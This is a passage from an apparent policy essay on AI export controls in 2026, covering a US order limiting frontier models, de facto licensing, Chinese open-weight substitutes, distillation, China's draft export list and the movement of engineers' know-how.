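Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI companies to show the government their most capable models before release. Under its own terms, the executive order could not be used to create a mandatory licensing system. But on 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release in early July.

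Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only, because companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished its detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Conner points out in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

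"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, which agreed to a delay of about two weeks, but a company that can lose its product overnight has good reason to agree. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with public disclosure and court review.

### What customers could use instead

The day after Anthropic switched off its models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised that no border could limit access to it. Sakana, a Japanese lab, promoted a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) see both as responses to the order. In Z.ai's case, only the marketing can have been a response, because training a leading model takes longer than a day.

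Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models gained share on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. They rose from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before the June order, and low prices probably explain much of it. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most companies can. The figures are good evidence that substitutes exist for everyday work, but they don't show that an open model could replace Mythos 5 for finding software flaws, which was the government's concern.

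### Distillation

A rival can also copy much of what a hosted model does without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the answers include the stronger model's reasoning, the weaker model can learn methods that its developer would otherwise have to discover through expensive experiments.

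A million answers averaging 2,000 tokens each come to 2 billion tokens, which would cost a developer $50,000 at $25 per million tokens. The developer would still need a decent model to start from and chips to train it on, and could learn only what the answers reveal. Distillation is therefore a partial substitute for research, data and computing power. It also weakens the case for hosting a model as a way to keep control of it, because every answer a company sells could become training material. The company can block suspicious accounts, but it has to distinguish distillers from ordinary heavy users, and a distiller can spread its questions over many accounts.

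Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* reports that some American officials wanted to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and many developers distil their own large models into smaller ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing products. Restrictions on Chinese models might reduce their developers' sales but wouldn't take back any outputs those developers had already collected.

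It is hard to say how much distillation has contributed to China's progress, because it overlaps with other explanations. For example, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic (computer-generated) data. If an American model generated some of that data, using it was distillation.

Better evidence would come from seeing whether Chinese models fall further behind after American companies cut off suspected distillers. If they do, distillation was probably important. If the gap stays the same, Chinese developers' own research probably matters more, unless they have found other ways to get the American models' answers.

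Chatham House proposes limits on who can use advanced models, what they can ask and how much. These would make distillation slower and more expensive, but would also inconvenience legitimate customers and require the main suppliers to act together.

### China's draft controls

China also moved to protect its models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of restricted and prohibited exports, 23 of them in AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out the details. Exporters would need a licence for any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or ranks in the world's top ten on public tests at the time of export. The draft would also restrict the technology for advanced AI agents, for designing AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and for linking more than 10,000 AI chips. It would prohibit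 exports of models trained on what China calls its "core data".

The top-ten condition adjusts as models improve, unlike the fixed limits on chips. A developer with a smaller model could wait until newer models pushed it out of the top ten and then export it freely. The condition would therefore protect a lead of a few months, which is perhaps the most a control on models can do.

| | US rule, January 2025 | US order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
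|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Closed models above a training threshold | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The largest or highest-ranked models |
| Use through the maker's servers | Not covered | Licence for every foreigner | Exempt |
| Published weights | Exempt | Not relevant | Exempt if already public |
| Position in early December 2026 | Not enforced | Lifted | Draft, with registration already required |

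China's exemption for hosted models covers websites, apps and APIs. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that the exemption could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while the government monitors transfers of the technology itself. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would need a licence, because the customer would hold a copy.

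Technology that is already public is also exempt, and no licence could make it secret again. New open-weight releases need a licence, but the ministry lists them among the cases that can get one automatically. This would let Chinese companies keep winning users with free models while giving officials a chance to stop a release before it becomes irreversible. The Chinese company MiniMax said in October that it had already registered some of its models for open-source release.

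China's commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, and that most AI technology would remain free to export. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes a Chinese professor who wanted to keep advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners. That reason is closer to the American case for protecting a lead.

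### Know-how that leaves with people

Even a perfect control on weights would not cover what engineers remember. Suppose a lab tries twenty training methods at $5 million each and only one works. A rival that tries them in random order will spend about $50 million on average to find it. If the rival hires an engineer who knows which one works, it spends $5 million plus the engineer's salary. Customs officers have nothing to inspect when the engineer changes jobs, and nobody can take the knowledge back afterward, as the Bucy task force warned.

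Liang Mong-song, a senior engineer at the chipmaker TSMC, left in 2009 and later worked for Samsung. TSMC sued, and a Taiwanese court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of China's SMIC, which began producing 14-nanometre chips about two years later, and later 7-nanometre ones. SMIC also had foreign machines and many other experienced engineers, so it is hard to say how much Liang contributed. The American restriction on helping advanced Chinese chip factories does not apply to Taiwanese or Korean engineers without US citizenship or residence.

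The United States treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. It can therefore limit what foreign employees see, but doing so seriously disrupts AI labs. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the research group MacroPolo that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States trained abroad. They add that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. The June order did not affect those who had become American citizens, but for two weeks it shut many of Anthropic's engineers out of the models they worked on.

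Excluding people from sensitive work can also send their knowledge to a rival. In 1950 the US government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California who had applied for American citizenship. It then kept him from leaving for five years, partly so that his knowledge would become outdated. He returned to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.
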